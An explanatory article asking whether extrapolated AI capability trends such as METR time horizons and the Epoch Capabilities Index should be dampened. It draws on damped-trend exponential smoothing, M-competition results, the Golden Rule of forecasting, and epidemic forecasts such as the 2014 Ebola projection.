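# Should extrapolated growth in AI capability forecasts be dampened?

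## What does it mean to dampen a growth forecast?

Dampening a growth forecast means assuming that growth will slow, and slow more the further ahead the forecast reaches. The forecaster starts from an extrapolation, which extends the pattern of past data forward in time, and then shrinks the projected growth rate step by step. Statisticians developed a standard method of doing this for business data in the 1980s. The question of whether to dampen forecasts has come up again with artificial intelligence because many well-known predictions about AI are extrapolations. Forecasters plot a measure of AI systems' capability against their release dates, draw a line through the points, and read off when the line will reach a level that matters. Assuming even modest slowing can delay that date by years.

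### Shapes of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period of time. Something that doubles each year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Its doubling time stays constant at one year, while the amount it gains each year rises. The formula is x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T), where x₀ is the starting value and T is the doubling time. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T, a straight line in t with slope 1/T.

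This is why charts of fast growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 16 to 32. Exponential growth is a straight line on such a chart. A longer doubling time makes the line flatter, and a bend in the line means the doubling time is changing.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
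|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Subexponential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 |

Subexponential growth has a doubling time that gets longer. The series in the table takes one year to get from 1 to 2, two years to get from 2 to 4, and four more to reach 8. It has no ceiling, though, and will eventually pass any number.

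In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter. In the table, the quantity doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third. Some such curves reach infinity on a finite date. If the first doubling takes a year and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, so nobody can take such a curve literally all the way to infinity.

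A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve. It starts out almost exponential, passes an inflection point (here at 50, between the sixth and seventh years) and then levels off at its ceiling. The textbook example is the total number of cases in an epidemic. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about AI forecasts, explains that infections multiply until hardly anyone is left to infect.

### Ways of correcting an exponential

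Forecasters who distrust an exponential extrapolation can adjust it in several different ways, and people arguing about "dampening" often conflate them. If a quantity is 1 today and has doubled over the past year, the unadjusted extrapolation is 32 in five years.

One correction shrinks the growth rate at every step. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, built the damped-trend method this way after noticing that most forecasting methods leave a trend unchanged however far ahead they project. Their method multiplies the projected trend by a damping factor, φ, at each further step. If a quantity has been doubling every year and φ is 0.8, the forecast adds 0.8 of a doubling in the first year, 0.64 in the next and 0.51 in the third. After five years the quantity has grown to about 6.4 times its starting value, instead of 32 times. All the future doublings add up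 to four, so the forecast levels off at 16 times the starting value. This limit follows from the choice of φ, without the forecaster entering it separately. With φ at 0.9, the doublings would add up to nine and the limit would be 512 times the starting value.

Imposing a ceiling instead starts with a claim about where growth must stop. With a ceiling of 100, the sigmoid reaches 24 after five years. With a ceiling of 1,000 it reaches 31, which is barely a correction. This approach works well when forecasters know the limit. An epidemiologist, for example, knows roughly how many people a disease could infect. Astral Codex Ten's example from technology is the airspeed record, where a good engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach a maximum of around 3,500 km/h. The corresponding limit for AI is much harder to estimate.

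A forecaster can also leave the curve unchanged and assign some probability to the trend breaking. Astral Codex Ten does this with Lindy's Law. Under this rule of thumb, someone who knows only how long a process has lasted should expect it to last about that long again. In one common version, a trend that has run for *t* years has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another *s* years. The essay dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and gets a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that it ends within two years.

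The effect on the forecast depends on whether the forecaster reports the median or the mean. Under the same rule, the trend has a 58% chance of surviving five more years. If growth stops when the trend breaks, the median forecast for year five is still 32, the same as without the correction, while the mean drops to about 21. The median falls below the uncorrected forecast only after seven years, when a break becomes more likely than not.

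Widening the uncertainty range does not by itself lower the central forecast. Suppose a forecaster replaces a range of 16 to 64 around a central value of 32 with a range of 8 to 128. The median stays at 32, and the mean probably rises, because the top of the range is now much further from the middle than the bottom is. Someone who expects less growth because the forecast is very uncertain therefore also needs a reason to think that the surprises will mostly be on the slow side.

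### Two measures of AI capability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in the field, the growth in AI models' time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure for measuring a time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the human time at which it reaches 50%. METR also reads an 80% time horizon from the same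 curve.

A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. It does not mean that the system works unattended for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person would. It also does not mean that the system can do any two-hour job. For example, METR (2026) puts time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Individual measurements are also rough. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

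The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and combines 41 benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one score per model. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long trends because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching many benchmarks together with one equation:

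score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is a sigmoid that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models put all the models on one scale, even those with no benchmarks in common. The equation contains no dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise smoothly over time.

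The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum. Only differences between scores are informative, so "a 10% rise in the ECI" has no meaning.

### Why the scale matters

Over the same few years, the time horizon has grown exponentially, while the best ECI score has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year since September 2024 according to Epoch AI. But Ho and colleagues found that the slope of the ECI trend nearly doubled in April 2024, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a METR finding that Anthropic's own benchmark index has risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025.

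The pictures do not contradict each other. When Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's measurements, the best fit was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

so that every fixed step in capability multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. In ECI points, one doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points when the index launched. If that rate still holds, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year, or a doubling time of a little over four months. The ECI behaves much like the logarithm of the time horizon, and the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line.

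Dampening therefore means something different on each scale. On the ECI it means fewer points each year: 14, then 11, then 9. Translated into time horizons, that is 2.8 doublings, then 2.2, then 1.8, so the time horizon still multiplies every year, only with a longer doubling time. Doing the same thing to the hours themselves is far more drastic. Suppose that a time horizon has gone from 8 to 16 hours over the past year:

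| Method | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 32 h | 64 h | 128 h |
| Doublings shrink, φ = 0.8 | 28 h | 43 h | 62 h |
| Same number of hours added each year | 24 h | 32 h | 40 h |
| Added hours shrink, φ = 0.8 | 22 h | 28 h | 32 h |

The row that adds the same number of hours each year has no damping factor, yet its growth rate falls from 50% to 33% to 25%. A forecaster who applies the damped-trend method to raw hours has in effect dampened twice. So dampening should mean a lengthening doubling time for the time horizon and a shrinking yearly gain in points for the ECI.

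Neither scale has much claim to being the true one. The ECI's even spacing depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. On the logarithm of the time horizon, equal steps are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend could bend as models pass through that range even if the underlying pace of progress doesn't change.

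The scales may also diverge at very high levels of capability. METR notes that a system with fully general intelligence would arguably have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it, and that time horizons should therefore grow superexponentially at some point. The same system need not have an infinite ECI score, so progress measured in ECI points could be slowing down while the time horizon rises rapidly.

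A forecast date stays the same when the scale changes, provided that the forecaster converts the dampening along with the rest of the forecast. For example, if a certain ECI score corresponds to a time horizon of one month, the forecast date for reaching either is the same. Disagreements are easier to follow when both sides state their forecasts as dates.

### The dispute

The case for dampening starts from the undisputed fact that no growth continues forever. A 16-hour time horizon that doubled every four months would reach about two million years after a decade. Money, electricity or tasks to measure would run out long before then. An exponential forecast will therefore eventually be too high, and its error will multiply with each further step. Supporters of dampening argue that forecasters who know a number will be too high should report a lower one. Leaving the curve unchanged is also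 a judgment, since it amounts to choosing a damping factor of exactly 1.

Some sceptics think that the overshoot has already begun. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that extrapolated time horizons far exceed the length of task AI can handle in real work, and that the gap is widening. Only the widening is an argument for dampening, because a constant gap would call only for a lower starting point. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's older tasks were ones that a computer could grade. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

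The argument against dampening is that knowing growth must end gives a forecaster almost no information about when. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so, as METR points out, tiny differences in early data can imply very different ceilings. In the examples above, a ceiling of 100 gives 7.5 in the third year and a ceiling of 1,000 gives 7.9, and no measurement of AI capability is nearly precise enough to tell those apart. Progress can also continue after one curve levels off. The airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of engine, each of which hit its own limit before a better one took over, until nobody had enough reason to build the next. A forecaster who dampens too early will underestimate growth, and that error compounds just as surely as an overestimate.

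Astral Codex Ten argues that anyone who says AI will level off before some worrying point should either model what drives progress and show where it runs out, or accept Lindy's Law as the default. But Lindy's Law is itself a mild correction for slowing. Applied to a trend that began in 2019, it supports a straight extrapolation, as a median forecast, only until about 2033.

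## How does the damped-trend method work, and how accurate has it been?

The damped-trend method belongs to exponential smoothing, a family of forecasting techniques that give recent observations more weight than old ones. According to *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005), Robert Brown, an analyst for the US Navy, devised the first version of exponential smoothing during the Second World War to track submarines and later used it to forecast demand for spare parts. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015), Everette Gardner, who also worked for the Navy, recalled worrying in the 1980s that forecasts of demand for repair parts were too high, which usually leads to excess stock. He and the statistician Eddie McKenzie developed the damped trend in response.

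### Level, trend and damping factor

They started from a method that Charles Holt had developed in the 1950s. A forecaster using Holt's method keeps two running estimates. The level, ℓ, is where the series stands apart from noise, and the trend, b, is how much it gains per period. Each new observation x changes both:

ℓ_t = α·x_t + (1 − α)(ℓ_{t−1} + b_{t−1})

b_t = γ(ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) + (1 − γ)·b_{t−1}

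The constants α and γ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how strongly the estimates react to new data. The forecast for h periods ahead is ℓ_t + h·b_t, so the forecasts lie on a straight line.

Suppose the level is 100, the trend is 10, and the next observation is 120, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. The forecast was 110, so the new level is halfway between 110 and 120, at 115. The level has risen by 15 instead of 10, so the trend rises to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The forecast for three periods ahead is 115 + 3 × 11 = 148.

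Gardner and McKenzie multiplied the trend by the damping factor φ every time it moves forward by one period. In both updating equations b_{t−1} becomes φ·b_{t−1}, and the forecast for h periods ahead becomes

ℓ_t + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·b_t

With φ = 0.9, the numbers above give a level of 114.5, a trend of 10.1 and a three-period forecast of about 139. The forecast is flat when φ is 0, and the method is the same as Holt's when φ is 1. A φ above 1 makes the trend grow exponentially. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie warned that this was probably dangerous in an automatic system.

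### The version for exponential growth

Adding a shrinking amount each period is the wrong shape for a quantity that multiplies. The multiplicative version replaces the trend b with a growth ratio r, which is 2 for a series that doubles every period:

ℓ_t = α·x_t + (1 − α)·ℓ_{t−1}·r_{t−1}^φ

r_t = γ(ℓ_t / ℓ_{t−1}) + (1 − γ)·r_{t−1}^φ

forecast = ℓ_t · r_t^(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

According to Gardner's review, Pegels published the undampened form in 1969 and Taylor added the damping factor in 2003. Taking logarithms of the forecast formula gives the additive one, with log r in place of b, so dampening an exponential is the same as dampening a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

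Here is what the formula does to a quantity that stands at 100 and has been doubling every period:

| Periods ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dampening | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | none |
| φ = 0.9 | 187 | 327 | 542 | 855 | 1,287 | 1,860 | 51,200 |
| φ = 0.8 | 174 | 271 | 387 | 514 | 645 | 774 | 1,600 |

The sum φ + φ² + φ³ + … approaches φ/(1 − φ), which gives the ceilings of nine doublings for φ = 0.9 and four for φ = 0.8. When φ is close to 1, a small change in it moves the ceiling a lot. Few forecasters could say whether they believe φ is 0.95 or 0.98, but the first allows 19 doublings and the second allows 49.

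The ceiling also moves with the data. If the quantity does double to 200 and the estimated ratio stays at 2, the ceiling for φ = 0.8 rises from 1,600 to 3,200. If the series kept doubling, the ceiling would keep doubling too, and every long-range forecast made along the way would be too low.

### A trend that can break at any time

For 25 years the method had a good record but little theory to explain it. In *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, McKenzie and Gardner (2010) supplied a model under which it is the optimal forecast. In their model, a series is a succession of straight runs. In each period, the current trend continues with probability φ. Otherwise, a new random slope, zero on average, replaces it. The chance that today's trend is still running h periods from now is φ^h, so the expected gain in that period is φ^h times today's trend. Adding up the expected gains produces the damped-trend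 formula.

φ then measures how persistent trends are. A trend lasts another φ/(1 − φ) periods on average, which is one period for φ = 0.5 and nine for φ = 0.9. Gardner considers it foolish to extrapolate any trend in the first case. It is no accident that the same expression gives the ceiling in doublings, since the ceiling is just the average number of doublings still to come.

In the 2010 model, trends break abruptly, and the forecast bends gently because it averages over futures in which the break comes at different times. Take the doubling series again with φ = 0.9, and suppose that growth stops for good when the trend breaks. As with Lindy's Law, the median stays at the undampened 6,400, since the trend has a 53% chance of surviving all six periods, and only the mean drops, to about 3,800. The damped-trend forecast of 1,860 is lower than either because it averages the number of doublings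 (4.2) before converting them into a quantity. With φ = 0.8, a break within four periods is more likely than not, and the median falls to 800, close to the damped-trend forecast of 774. So even someone who fully accepts the 2010 model shouldn't always report the damped-trend forecast.

The assumption that new slopes average zero seems fair for spare-part demand, which can fall as easily as rise, but it is a strong claim for AI capability because it means that progress would on average stop after a break. The one clear break in the ECI so far, in April 2024, was an acceleration. If slopes after a break tend to be positive, the projected growth rate should shrink towards their average instead of towards zero, and projected capability would have no ceiling.

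### Choosing the damping factor

Forecasters usually estimate φ from the data. They try combinations of α, γ and φ on past observations and keep the one that forecasts one period ahead with the smallest squared errors. A strong trend with little noise leads to a φ near 1, and an erratic trend leads to a lower one. Gardner's rule of thumb is that forecasters may as well leave out the trend when φ is below about 0.5.

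Some forecasters use default values for the constants, but Gardner argued in a 2005 review that good search algorithms leave no excuse for this. Fildes and colleagues, cited in the review, compared approaches on 261 telecommunications series and found that refitting the constants before every forecast worked better than setting them arbitrarily or fitting them once. In *Fitting the damped trend method of exponential smoothing*, Gardner and Acar (2019) also found that careful optimisation made forecasts significantly more accurate, and that minimising absolute errors usually worked better than minimising squared errors.

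However, φ is hard to fit from one-period errors when growth is fast. For the doubling series, φ = 0.9 lowers the forecast for the next period by only 7%, from 200 to 187, which ordinary measurement noise could easily hide. But the same φ lowers the forecast for six periods ahead by a factor of 3.4.

### The first M-competition

The main evidence for the method comes from the M-competitions, a series of contests organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. For the first, in 1982, Makridakis and colleagues collected 1,001 series: 181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. Most were company sales, industry sales, macroeconomic figures or population statistics. They withheld the last 6 observations of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, then tested how well 21 automatic methods predicted them. Methods that projected a straight line typically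 overshot at long range.

Gardner and McKenzie then ran their own method on the same series, alongside Holt's. These are the errors as a percentage of the actual value:

| Periods ahead | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, straight line | 8.7 | 12.8 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 24.8 | 18.1 |
| Mean error, damped trend | 8.3 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 16.2 |
| Median error, straight line | 4.5 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 8.8 |
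| Median error, damped trend | 4.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 11.9 | 8.4 |

Dampening reduced the mean error by about a tenth, and by more at long range. The median error hardly changed, and at six periods ahead it got slightly worse. This suggests that much of the benefit came from a minority of series in which the straight line overshot badly. Gardner and McKenzie got a bigger improvement just by choosing different starting values for the level and trend in Holt's method, which reduced the mean error from 22.9% in Makridakis's version to 18.1%.

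The results also depended on the kind of series. Gardner and McKenzie looked more closely at a sample of 111 series. Most of the yearly series had a strong trend, and the fitted φ was below 1 for only about 20% of them. For these yearly series, the damped trend was about as accurate as the straight line. The quarterly and monthly series were much more erratic. The fit dampened the trend in more than 70% of them, and accuracy improved.

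FORSYS, a commercial system by Lewandowski in the same competition, dampened the trend in every series, and more strongly in noisier ones. It generally had the best median error in the competition, but it also produced some extremely large errors. When a series had a strong trend, FORSYS's long-range forecasts were well below the data. Gardner and McKenzie called the strategy overly conservative. Their own method did better on average because it could leave a trend undamped.

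### M3 and later comparisons

In the M3 competition in 2000, which used 3,003 series, the damped trend had an average symmetric error of 13.6%. Symmetric error divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Gardner's 2005 review compares the damped trend with a more elaborate procedure by Hyndman and colleagues, which chooses one of 24 models for each series. The damped trend had a lower error on the yearly series (17.2% against 18.5%) and the quarterly series (9.3% against 9.9%), and the two were almost the same on the monthly series. These results are good evidence that the method is robust, but they don't isolate the effect of dampening, because many of the 24 models also had damped trends.

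The Theta method, one method that beat the damped trend in M3, is equivalent to simple smoothing plus a fixed trend with half the slope of a line through the data. It therefore also cuts the trend, but by the same proportion however far ahead it forecasts.

Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, went back to the M3 series to see which methods the fitting procedure had selected. The damped trend contains ten simpler methods as special cases, which appear when one or more of its constants take an extreme value. The full method, in which the trend is dampened and keeps adjusting to new data, was selected for only 43% of the series. Some form of dampening was present in 84%, counting the special cases. When Gardner and McKenzie estimated the starting values from all the observations instead of the first five, those figures dropped to 28% and 70%.

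| Share of M3 series with some dampening | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values from the first five observations | 71% | 79% | 93% | 84% |
| Starting values from all observations | 57% | 66% | 78% | 70% |

The most common special case, found in about a quarter of the series, was a fixed early trend that gradually shrinks to zero and never adjusts to later data. In these series, φ mostly removes an old estimate of the trend, so it provides little evidence about whether current growth will slow down. The trend remained undampened in 15% of the series with the first kind of starting value and in 30% with the second.

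Outside the competitions, Gardner tested the method on a US Navy system with more than 50,000 inventory items. Compared with simple smoothing, which has no trend, the damped trend let the Navy hold $30 million (7%) less stock without making customers wait longer. The straight-line version consistently overestimated demand. But for telecommunications series collected by Fildes, which had little noise and very consistent trends, the best choice was another method, the robust trend. This is the closest thing in this literature to a test on steady trends, though those trends pointed downwards, so it doesn't test growth.

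The M4 competition extended the contest to 100,000 series and included machine-learning methods. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined several methods. This is an argument for averaging the dampened and undampened forecasts when a forecaster is unsure which to use. In the worked example, the geometric average of 6,400 and 1,860 is about 3,450.

### The Golden Rule

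Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, built the case for dampening into a general principle, "be conservative". Their first idea had been that forecasters should predict less change when they are uncertain. They dropped it because a large change is sometimes what the evidence supports, for example when a poor country has just removed major barriers to trade. A conservative forecast, in their final definition, is one that agrees with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They turned this into 28 guidelines, four of which cover when to modify a trend:

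- The series is variable or unstable.
- The past trend conflicts with the causal forces at work.
- The forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.
- The short-term and long-term trends point in different directions.

The support for these guidelines is uneven. For unstable series, they found eight papers in which dampening reduced errors by 12% on average. (An earlier review by Armstrong had found 4.6%.) Five of the eight are Gardner's own papers or reports on the M-competitions, so the average largely repeats the evidence above. For trends that conflict with causal forces, one paper found that ignoring the trend reduced errors by 31%. The 43% figure for long forecasts also comes from one paper, which didn't test dampening but forecast the sales of new drugs from the growth of similar drugs. They had no measured evidence for the last guideline.

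They also wrote that dampening is not conservative when it departs from a consistent long-term trend with well-supported and persistent causes. Their example was Moore's Law, which they described as computer performance doubling roughly every two years. A forecast in which Moore's Law weakened would break the rule unless there was strong evidence that the causes had changed. Dampening is also not conservative when a causal change, such as the launch of a substantially improved product, should speed growth up. So people can't just cite the Golden Rule to justify dampening AI forecasts; they first have to argue about what is driving the trend and whether it will last.

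In his comment on the Golden Rule, Gardner accepted the principle but objected to leaving so much to judgment. It is hard to tell by eye when a series is unstable enough to dampen, so he would fit the damped trend first and estimate φ from the data. He agreed with the guideline on unstable series but had reservations about the other three. Changes in causal forces are hard to spot as they happen. He thought it too cautious to dampen whenever the forecast is longer than the history, because his own forecasts for airlines often had to reach further than the relevant data, with strong reasons to expect growth throughout. He also knew of no evidence for pulling a short-term trend back towards the long-term one. Although he quoted Schnaars's advice to cut every trend estimate, he conceded that damped-trend forecasts may be too low for strongly trending series.

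The point at which the guideline on long forecasts applies depends on when the trend starts. It would apply only to forecasts beyond 2033 for an AI trend that began in 2019, but to forecasts beyond the spring of 2029 for the faster ECI trend that began in April 2024.

Fildes and Petropoulos were warier of rules in general. In *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), they welcomed the main ideas but thought that the rule deals with the average situation and that forecasters shouldn't apply it automatically. *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015) replied that the rule's critics had not challenged its logic or evidence, and that breaking a single guideline was likely to raise errors by 44%. That figure covers all the guidelines together, and most of them have nothing to do with trends.

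### How far this carries over to AI

The strongest result in this literature is that straight-line extrapolations of noisy business data tend to overshoot, and that dampening them helps somewhat. AI capability data differ from business data in three ways that matter a lot for forecasting.

Steady exponentials were rare in the tests. Gardner and McKenzie grouped their results by how often the data were recorded and didn't separate out exponential growth, but the size of the errors shows this. For a series that has just doubled from 50 to 100, the additive method can forecast at most about 400 six periods later. If the doubling continues, the series reaches 6,400, and a forecast of 400 has a symmetric error of 176%. The damped trend's average error on the yearly M3 series, six years ahead, was 24%. If one in seven of those series had doubled every year, their errors alone would have pushed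 the average above 24%.

The choice of φ also matters much more when growth is fast. For a company whose sales grow by 3% a year, φ = 0.9 lowers the six-year forecast by 5%, so dampening does little harm if sales keep growing at that rate. For a quantity that doubles every year, the same φ lowers the forecast by 71%. An average gain of a tenth on slow-growing series is therefore not enough to show whether dampening is worthwhile for fast-growing ones.

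The effect of a damping factor depends on the length of the period it applies to. Suppose that an AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours and that time horizons have been doubling every four months. If φ is 0.9 per month, the forecast can never exceed about 76 hours. If φ is 0.9 per four months, the ceiling is 8,192 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. If φ is 0.9 per year, it is about a million years of full-time work. The tests on business data covered at most 6 yearly, 8 quarterly or 18 monthly steps, and they don't show which of these periods to use for AI.

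The practice of fitting φ to the series in question does transfer to AI forecasts. On a long, clean exponential, the fitted φ is close to 1, which means hardly any dampening. AI capability series are short and roughly measured, so they don't rule out a lower value, but a forecaster who picks one is relying on a view about AI, with little evidence from the M-competitions to support it.

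## Did dampening improve forecasts of epidemics?

Epidemics are a better test of dampening than business time series because cases often double every few days or weeks at first, the growth always ends, and forecasters find out within months how wrong they were. Dampening usually improved forecasts more than about two weeks ahead, but some forecasters predicted a slowdown too early and did badly.

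### Why epidemics slow

The textbook reason is that a disease runs out of people to infect. Suppose each infected person meets a fixed number of others every day and passes the disease on to some of them. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the total number of infections, I, grows exponentially at a rate r. If only K people are within the disease's reach, a share I/K of those meetings will eventually be with people who have already had it, and growth slows to

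dI/dt = r·I·(1 − I/K)

The solution is the logistic curve, a sigmoid with a ceiling at K and an inflection point at K/2. In principle, biology determines the ceiling. New infections start to fall once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune yet. But early estimates of R₀ for COVID-19 ranged from 1.5 to 6.5 (Blanco, Stafford and colleagues, 2021, *A simple model for the total number of SARS-CoV-2 infections*), which puts the threshold anywhere between 33% and 85% of the population.

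Epidemics often slowed long before they neared any such ceiling. Artzrouni (2020), in *Are models useful?*, notes that even if China's true total in its first COVID-19 wave was ten times the official one, fewer than one person in a thousand had caught the disease. Lockdowns, quarantine and social distancing had stopped it. People who are frightened enough also keep away from each other without being ordered to. A disease can also run out of susceptible people in one household or village while the rest of the country is untouched.

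People and governments do more to slow an epidemic as cases rise. They also respond to forecasts, so a frightening forecast can prompt measures that make it wrong. The undampened curve may be the right forecast of what would happen if behaviour and policy stayed the same. Forecasting what will actually happen requires guessing how people will react, and dampening is a crude way to do that without modelling their behaviour.

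### The generalised-growth model

Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, use an equation that lets growth slow without saying why:

dC/dt = r·C^p

C is the total number of cases so far, and p is a number between 0 and 1. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is 0, the same number of new cases appears every day. In between, growth is subexponential, and the total at time t is

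C(t) = (r(1 − p)t + C(0)^(1−p))^(1/(1−p))

Dividing the first equation by C gives a growth rate of r/C^(1−p), so every doubling of the total cuts the growth rate by the same fraction. With p = 0.6, the cut is 24%, and each doubling takes about 1.3 times as long as the one before. Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases and is growing at a rate that would double it in a week if it held steady. The first doubling takes 8 days, the second 11 and the third 14.

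| Total cases after | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (p = 1) | 400 | 1,600 | 25,600 | 409,600 |
| p = 0.9 | 366 | 1,160 | 8,240 | 42,500 |
| p = 0.6 | 301 | 646 | 1,860 | 3,900 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 per week | 271 | 514 | 1,010 | 1,320 |

Unlike the damped trend, the generalised-growth model shrinks the growth rate only as cases accumulate. It has no ceiling, and with p above 0.5 the number of new cases per day rises forever, so the model can describe an epidemic's rise but can't predict its peak.

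The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic among British livestock infected 2,026 farms, and new infections peaked on its 43rd day. In *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017) fitted the model to longer and longer stretches of the daily reports and forecast the following ten days each time. After the first ten days or so, the model's forecasts followed the rise well, while those from an exponential got steadily worse.

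But with only 10 to 15 days of data, the plausible values of p ranged from about 0.5 to 1, so nobody could have told slowing growth from exponential growth. The estimate settled at around 0.6 after 20 days, when nearly half of the growth phase was over. Shanafelt and colleagues also switched to a model with a ceiling for forecasts around and after the peak. They knew when the peak had come, but a forecaster in March 2001 would have had to guess when to switch.

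The evidence from Ebola mostly describes past growth rather than testing forecasts. Chowell and Viboud report that p averaged about 0.6 across the affected districts of West Africa in 2014 and 2015, but ranged from about 0.1 in Bomi in Liberia and Kenema in Sierra Leone to nearly 1 in Margibi, Bombali and Bo. *Data-driven estimation of the instantaneous reproduction number and growth rates* also fits past growth, and puts p mostly below 0.5 for the 2022 mpox outbreaks in seven European countries. So subexponential growth is common, but the Ebola average would have been a poor guide to p in any one district.

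Chowell and Viboud's own forecasting test used simulated outbreaks that grew barely slower than exponentially (p = 0.96). They fitted both models to the first 15 days and forecast the next 15. The exponential forecasts soon became badly wrong. With their settings (one initial case and r = 0.4 per day), the underlying curve passes 217 cases on day 15 and reaches about 18,000 on day 30. Even an exponential with exactly the right total and growth rate on day 15 would reach 27,000. The generalised-growth model was bound to forecast better because it had generated the data, but the size of the gap shows how quickly a slight departure from exponential growth affects forecasts.

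### The 2014 Ebola projection

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a projection of Ebola cases that was about 25 times higher than the number later reported. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, used reports up to late August, when cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. It projected that if those trends continued without further intervention or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have 550,000 reported cases by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million cases after correcting for underreporting. CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015) gives the count on January 25 as 22,092, including cases in Guinea.

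The projection did well over the first two weeks. It was 9% too high for Liberia on September 9 and 7% too low for Sierra Leone on September 13. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared it with reported cases again at the end of December, when its accuracy differed greatly between the two countries. The "dampened" column below is a rough calculation of what the generalised-growth model would have projected. It starts from the September counts, with doubling times of 17 days for Liberia and 40 for Sierra Leone, and sets p to the district average of 0.6, which nobody knew at the time.

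| | Reported, September 9–13 | CDC projection for December 27 | Dampened, p = 0.6 | Reported by December 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 2,407 | 226,000 | 31,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 1,620 | 7,600 | 6,400 | 9,409 |

Dampening would have reduced the error for Liberia from a factor of 28 to a factor of 4. For Sierra Leone, it would have lowered a forecast that was already too low. The net improvement is large, but it comes entirely from Liberia, where growth was faster.

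Meltzer and colleagues projected that 550,000 people would catch Ebola if nothing changed. They didn't predict that this would happen, so the outcome isn't a clean test of exponential forecasting. Their report also includes a scenario in which 70% of patients are in treatment units or safer home care by late December, and the epidemic is almost over by January 20. They described the higher projections as very unlikely once the planned measures were in place.

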